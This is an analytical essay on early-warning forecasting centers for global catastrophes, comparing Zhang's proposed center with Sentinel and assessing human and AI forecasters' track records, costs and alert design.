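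Even on ordinary questions about AI, forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that excellent forecasters were an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The more recent misses are on questions a few months to two years ahead, the kind the center would handle. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

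Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September.

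These errors are all in the same direction, and a warning center that made them would issue its alerts late. They are not independent, however. AI progress sped up in 2024, so anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have been wrong about many benchmarks at once. Todd says that he made this mistake, corrected it by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. The center could presumably learn from its errors too, but perhaps too late for the crisis that mattered. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so simply speeding up every forecast about AI would be a mistake.

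Political events may be even harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people built excellent forecasting records by taking trends in AI capabilities seriously, but that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI goes. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario that got most of its technical predictions right but most of its political ones wrong. Many of the events a center would want to predict, such as a government taking control of an AI company, are political.

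AI has one advantage over pandemics as a subject for the center. Alexander points out that effective altruists take forecasts seriously and are heavily involved in AI safety, so a good forecast could quickly affect grants and policy work.

### AI systems as forecasters

Zhang's plan assumed that people would make the forecasts. By November 2026, according to Alexander, AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind as AI agents took five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting tournament (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with a company that makes such agents, but readers can check the result on the public leaderboard.

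In another Metaculus comparison, *FutureEval spring results*, professional forecasters still beat the bots. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. That gives no good reason to think the system and the superforecasters differed in accuracy, but it doesn't show that they were equal.

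The superforecasters had also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

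A more important objection for the center is that a system can score well on ForecastBench by staying close to market prices. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current price. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. The center would often be asking about an outbreak or a secret military plan for which no good market exists.

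Tests on past events have a different weakness, because a system may find the answer while searching for evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* raises this possibility about a system that seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 old questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The system was also ahead only after a statistical correction that the researchers had not applied to the crowd. The Metaculus Cup is better evidence because live tournaments avoid the problem of leaked answers.

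Cheap AI forecasts would change the center's budget more than its purpose. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. AI systems could update thousands of forecasts whenever new evidence arrived, including the many conditional forecasts needed to search for warning indicators. But these systems, like everyone else, have underestimated AI progress, so a center that relied on them would probably still warn about AI too late.

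## What was built afterwards

Soon after proposing the center, Zhang began looking for someone to run it. A reader he calls Alex D had responded enthusiastically to the post, and by the end of 2022 the two had been meeting weekly for months. They named the project Farpoint. Alex D would head it, and Zhang would advise him lightly. In Rethink Priorities' report on his team's first year, Zhang described Alex D as close to an ideal founder, with experience in epidemic and cyber threat intelligence, forecasting and management. Farpoint was still seeking funding, and Rethink Priorities had not yet incubated it.

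Raising money was difficult at the time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become some of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and tech stocks had been falling all year. Zhang guessed that total EA funding had halved twice since January, and concluded that his team should favor small, highly cost-effective projects over very scalable ones. The team had been moving that way before the crash, partly because it found good small projects much more easily than good large ones. A center with hundreds of staff might therefore have struggled even if FTX had survived.

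It is unclear whether Farpoint ever got its funding. Alex D's background closely matches that of Alex Demarsh, a biosecurity consultant and former vice president of data science at BlueDot, which tracks infectious diseases. *Sentinel Funding Memo* lists Demarsh as an adviser to Sentinel in 2024. If they are the same person, Zhang's search helped Sentinel, though not the organization he was trying to start.

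### ALERT and the case for acting late

In April 2022, a few weeks after Zhang's post, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit proposed a standing emergency response team called ALERT. Their proposal complements Zhang's, which described in detail how the center would reach a forecast but only sketched how anyone would act on it.

Leech and Kulveit thought that the best realistic chance to influence the most important moments in history often comes while the events are happening. By then, it is easier to tell what an action will lead to, more resources are going to the problem, and powerful people are making decisions. Kulveit's experience with Epidemic Forecasting fits this argument well. The two did grant that steady work long beforehand might be the best way to influence such moments.

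Sentinel's funding memo quotes Leech and Kulveit's argument at length, and Leech is on Sentinel's August 2024 list of ten emergency responders. The list includes fewer than ten actual reservists, because it counts Sentinel's two founders and Demarsh, who was acting more as a mentor than as a reservist.

### Sentinel

Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, runs Sentinel with Rai Sur, who previously cofounded a crypto startup. Sempere leads the forecasting, and Sur took charge of emergency response. They began in March 2024 with $10,000 raised through the charity funding site Manifund. By July they had another $85,000 from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. In late 2024 they asked for about $350,000 to $850,000 a year.

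The memo recommends Zhang's post for more on early-warning forecasting centers, so Sempere and Sur knew about the proposal. This does not show that the proposal led them to start Sentinel, since similar ideas were already circulating among EA forecasters.

Sempere and Sur add their own reason for working on short time scales. Most people who try to reduce existential risk rely on a view of how the future will go, and may not find out for years whether it is right. If it is wrong, much of their work will be wasted. A team that waits until a crisis starts to develop has less time to act but knows much more about what it is dealing with.

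Sentinel is a small fraction of the size of Zhang's center, and it differs in other ways too:

| | Zhang's center | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 to 1,000 | Two founders, five part-time forecasters and a junior developer (November 2025) |
| Yearly cost | $10–200 million, if each person costs $200,000 | About $300,000 |
| Readers | EA funders and others who could respond, in private | Anyone, through a weekly brief and Twitter |
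| Spotting signals | Teams that read the news and data feeds | Software that sifts news, tweets and Reddit posts |
| Forecasting | Standing questions every 3 to 12 months, urgent ones within 24 hours | New questions from each week's news, and special analyses of worrying events |
| Trigger for an alert | A probability fixed in advance | The forecasters' view that the risk is high enough |
| Response team | A possible variant | Part of the plan from the start, but short of money |

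By the earlier break-even calculation, each real warning from Sentinel would need to save about 67,000 lives in the 1-in-1,000 case, compared with 9 million for a large center. But five part-time forecasters would probably detect fewer catastrophes than 200 full-time staff, and nobody knows how many fewer.

Zhang expected high pay to attract talent, but Sentinel's forecasters work for less than the market rate because they believe in the mission. Sempere and Sur wrote in *Sentinel*, their November 2025 funding appeal, that spending on forecasters was about $85,000 a year. They wanted to triple that amount, but said that forecasters are generally better value part-time.

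### Software in place of signal teams

Zhang wanted people to read the news all day and tell their colleagues what mattered. By 2024, Sentinel was using language models to go through about 2 million news items a week. A year later, Sentinel was also processing tweets and had begun to add Reddit. The work took about half an engineer's time and $500 a month in model fees.

The forecasters' attention is now the scarcer resource. If the software wrongly flagged one item in 100,000, they would have 20 false leads to check every week, or 200 if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000. A stricter filter would save them time but miss more of the faint early signs they are looking for.

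Broader coverage is also expensive. Sempere and Sur wanted to watch about 100,000 Reddit forums for strange symptoms, social unrest and AI incidents. They estimated that each forum would cost 50 cents, so a single pass would cost about $50,000, as much as they hoped to spend on model fees in a year. They were reducing the cost by having a cheap model read everything first and pass only the promising material to a better one.

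### Public by default

Sentinel's approach to publishing is nearly the opposite of what Zhang recommended. It releases its forecasts publicly every week, with the range of the forecasters' answers and often their reasons. The newsletter grew from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in the year to November 2025. Sempere and Sur say its readers include people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US government.

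They see publishing as preparation for a crisis, because people are more likely to act on a warning from someone they already read. Their model is *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay in which Jacob Falkovich used his reputation to give readers permission to take COVID-19 seriously. They also say that about half their forecasters lean left and half lean right, which they think gives them credibility with readers who would distrust an EA organization. This is a sensible way to address the kind of disbelief US intelligence met in Kyiv.

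Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, the summary of the 23 February 2026 issue gives a 12% chance that an oil tanker will reach Cuba by the end of April, while the main text gives 6.5%. The 6.5% figure and its range match those for a different question in the same issue, so it is probably a copying error. The error did no harm there, but in a private system that sends alerts based on a fixed threshold, it could affect whether anyone was warned about a threat.

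Sentinel also earns a little money from publishing. In late 2025, its newsletter was free to read, but 39 people were paying a total of $26,100 a year for it. A commenter asked whether the team could earn more by betting on prediction markets, as a hedge fund would. Sempere replied that doing this well would take too much of his time, but that he was considering it as a fallback if Sentinel failed.

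### The response team

If another organization was equipped to deal with a catastrophe, Sempere and Sur wanted the response team's reservists to try to get it to act sooner. If there was no such organization, or it wasn't acting, the reservists would do the work themselves until someone more capable took over. Between emergencies, they would practice on smaller crises and work out how to reach influential people quickly.

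Some early readers of the plan thought Sentinel should stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. Sempere and Sur admitted that the response team was unproven, but argued that working closely with forecasters would save time and let them recruit people with the right skills as a threat grew. They also thought talented independents could do better than both governments and professional responders on unfamiliar threats. Their main example was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group they credited with saving thousands of lives by phoning pharmacies to find out where Californians could get a COVID-19 vaccine.

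VaccinateCA is good evidence that private citizens can achieve a lot in a crisis. It is weaker evidence for attaching a response team to an early-warning center, because the volunteers started about a year into the pandemic and didn't need a forecast to know that vaccines were scarce.

In 2025, Sentinel did less on emergency response because it was short of funds. By November it had raised $700,000 of the roughly $1.6 million it wanted, and none of the money raised was for the response team. Sempere and Sur had also decided that hand-picking reservists was too limiting. They wanted an alert system that volunteers could sign up for themselves, listing their skills. They also wanted a head of emergency response, regular drills and $100,000 that they could spend within a day. All of this would have cost about $425,000.

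In mid-2026, Sentinel still promised on its website that its forecasters would alert the response team first and the public second if a catastrophe loomed. But forecasting is much easier to fund year after year than a team that may have nothing to do, because forecasters publish something every week, while responders can show donors only drills until an emergency comes. Sempere and Sur acknowledge that much of Sentinel's impact depends on what people do with its forecasts in a major catastrophe.

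### The forecasting record

In 2024, Sentinel correctly predicted that the WHO would declare mpox, then spreading in central Africa, an international public health emergency. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but this one was about an official decision on a known outbreak, so it doesn't show that Sentinel could have spotted the outbreak before health authorities did.

Sentinel's overall Brier score was 0.1777 in November 2025, better than the 0.25 that someone would get by giving every event 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event either 23% or 77% would score about the same as Sentinel. But the score depends heavily on the questions. If Sentinel asked only about events that happen one time in 20, anyone could score 0.0475 by always answering 5%.

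Sempere and Sur also say that they don't select questions for difficulty and aren't sure what to compare the score with. They suggest Metaculus's score on AI questions or the scores of individual Samotsvety members, but those forecasters were answering different questions. Comparing Sentinel's forecasts with same-day forecasts from a market or another team on the same questions would be more informative.

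The war between the US and Iran allows one such comparison. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, published these forecasts of a US strike:

| Date of forecast | By 8 March | By the end of March | By the end of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | – | 48% | 69% |
| 23 February | 38% | 66% | 79% |

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, five days after the second set of forecasts. The forecasters had drawn on public evidence. A second aircraft carrier was on its way, at least 60 fighter jets were parked at a base in Jordan, and about three times as many aircraft were in place as for the previous year's strikes. Trump had also hinted that he would decide by about 1 March. The evidence against an attack was that negotiators were due to meet again that Thursday.

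After the war began, Sempere wrote that the prediction market Polymarket had put the chance of a strike before April at 20.5%. If both figures refer to the same event, Sentinel's estimate of 66% was about three times the market's. Someone who had thought each equally likely to be the better guide should now favor Sentinel by about three to one.

That is a reasonable amount of evidence from one event, but it should be discounted. The three probabilities from 23 February are about the same attack, so they don't count as three successes. Sempere also chose the comparison after he knew the result, and forecasters are more likely to mention cases where they beat the market. In early November 2025, Sentinel gave a 52% chance that the US would carry out an airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December, down from 61% a week earlier. The US attack that captured President Maduro came in January. Neither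 case can show whether Sentinel is calibrated, which would take dozens of forecasts at similar probabilities.

The summary of the 23 February issue has forecasts about when the US would strike, how long the strikes would last and whether Iran would respond with deadly cyberattacks, but none about the Strait of Hormuz, which carries around 20% of the world's oil. Eight weeks later, the strait was largely closed and the head of the International Energy Agency was warning that Europe had perhaps six weeks of jet fuel left. Zhang wanted better questions as well as more accurate answers, and in this case a question about shipping might have been more useful than a slightly more accurate forecast of the strike.

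The forecast does not seem to have triggered an alert either. The 23 February issue has a green square in its title, and the issue published two days after the war began has a yellow circle. If these are alert levels, Sentinel raised its level only after the war started, so the case tested its forecasts but not its alerts. Waiting may be the right policy for an organization that watches for global catastrophes, since a strike on Iran need not lead to one.

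### How much good Sentinel thinks it does

Sempere and Sur estimate that with full funding Sentinel would reduce existential risk by 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 1 chance in 2,900, with a range from 0.4 to 11 basis points. Their rough benchmark is $20 million per basis point, which assumes the world has $20 billion to prevent a 10% risk. At $1.6 million for 3.5 basis points, Sentinel would cost under $500,000 per basis point, making it more than 40 times as cost-effective as the benchmark requires.

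Taken literally, this means one small team would remove about 0.35% of all existential risk with 0.008% of the money. That could be true if almost nobody else were doing this kind of work, but it is a lot to believe about an organization that has not yet had to respond to a global catastrophe. Sempere and Sur say the estimate may be too optimistic because it is their own. They also call it a lower bound in one sense, because it leaves out benefits such as helping readers understand the news. They published the model so that others can change its assumptions.

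The estimate also applies to a fully funded Sentinel, including the response team that donors had not paid for. If much of the benefit depends on that team, the existing organization is worth considerably less than estimated.

### Watching AI

Sentinel does some of what Zhang hoped someone would eventually do for AI, though it forecasts specific dangers rather than a point of no return. In April 2026, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, Sentinel's forecasters estimated a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. They estimated a 1.6% chance of an attack followed by a fall of at least 27% in the US stock market.

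The forecasters disagreed widely about the worst outcomes. Each estimated a level of damage that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and the estimates ranged from $10 billion to $300 billion. An alert based on the highest estimate would go out far sooner than one based on the lowest.

The same problem affects conditional forecasts, which a center would need to find warning indicators. In the same issue, the forecasters put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% if enough states agree to elect the president by national popular vote, and 1.6% if they don't. Most of the difference seems to come from one forecaster, who gave 7% with the agreement and 2.5% without it. With only five forecasters, it is hard to tell whether a difference like this is a warning sign or one person's opinion.

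Sempere and Sur contrast their approach with that of Epoch and METR, two research groups that track AI trends, and the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios. They consider trends valuable but brittle, and think scenarios fail when they depend on many uncertain steps. They would rather follow particular threats as they appear, such as autonomous drones or people developing delusions after using chatbots. This seems right for political surprises. But people who extrapolated trends have often forecast AI capabilities better than people who waited for each new event, so a center would need to both follow threats and extrapolate trends.

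### Other forecasters and governments

The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and surveys experts. In late 2025, Sempere and Sur thought its academic publications, which take months or years, were too slow for a fast-moving crisis. That objection has weakened since September 2026, when the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which AI systems forecast catastrophes without human forecasters. The dashboard covers AI, biological and cyber risks and runs every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each AI system searches for evidence and submits a probability with a short explanation. The systems also estimate how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

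This is close to an automated version of Zhang's cold teams. The level of risk on such a dashboard is hard to trust because people disagree so much about it. The Forecasting Research Institute cites experts who put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%. A sudden rise could still be informative even if the starting level is wrong, as long as somebody is watching and knows how to respond.

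The Swift Centre, a British forecasting organization, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research institute RAND, are closer to consultancies or research programs than to the alarm system Zhang proposed. Two of Sentinel's forecasters, Lisa Murillo and Vidur Kapur, have worked with both, and Kapur also forecasts for Good Judgment and a hedge fund. Because some of the same people may be behind each forecast, agreement among these organizations is weaker evidence than it seems. This overlap also suggests that a center with hundreds of staff would have to train most of its forecasters itself.

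None of these organizations is the government center that Zhang considered as a variant. The US intelligence community's plan for a crowdsourced forecasting tool, which Morgan Muir announced, comes closer because it would give officials probabilities. To turn such a tool into an early-warning center, a government would also have to decide in advance which probabilities require a response and who must respond.
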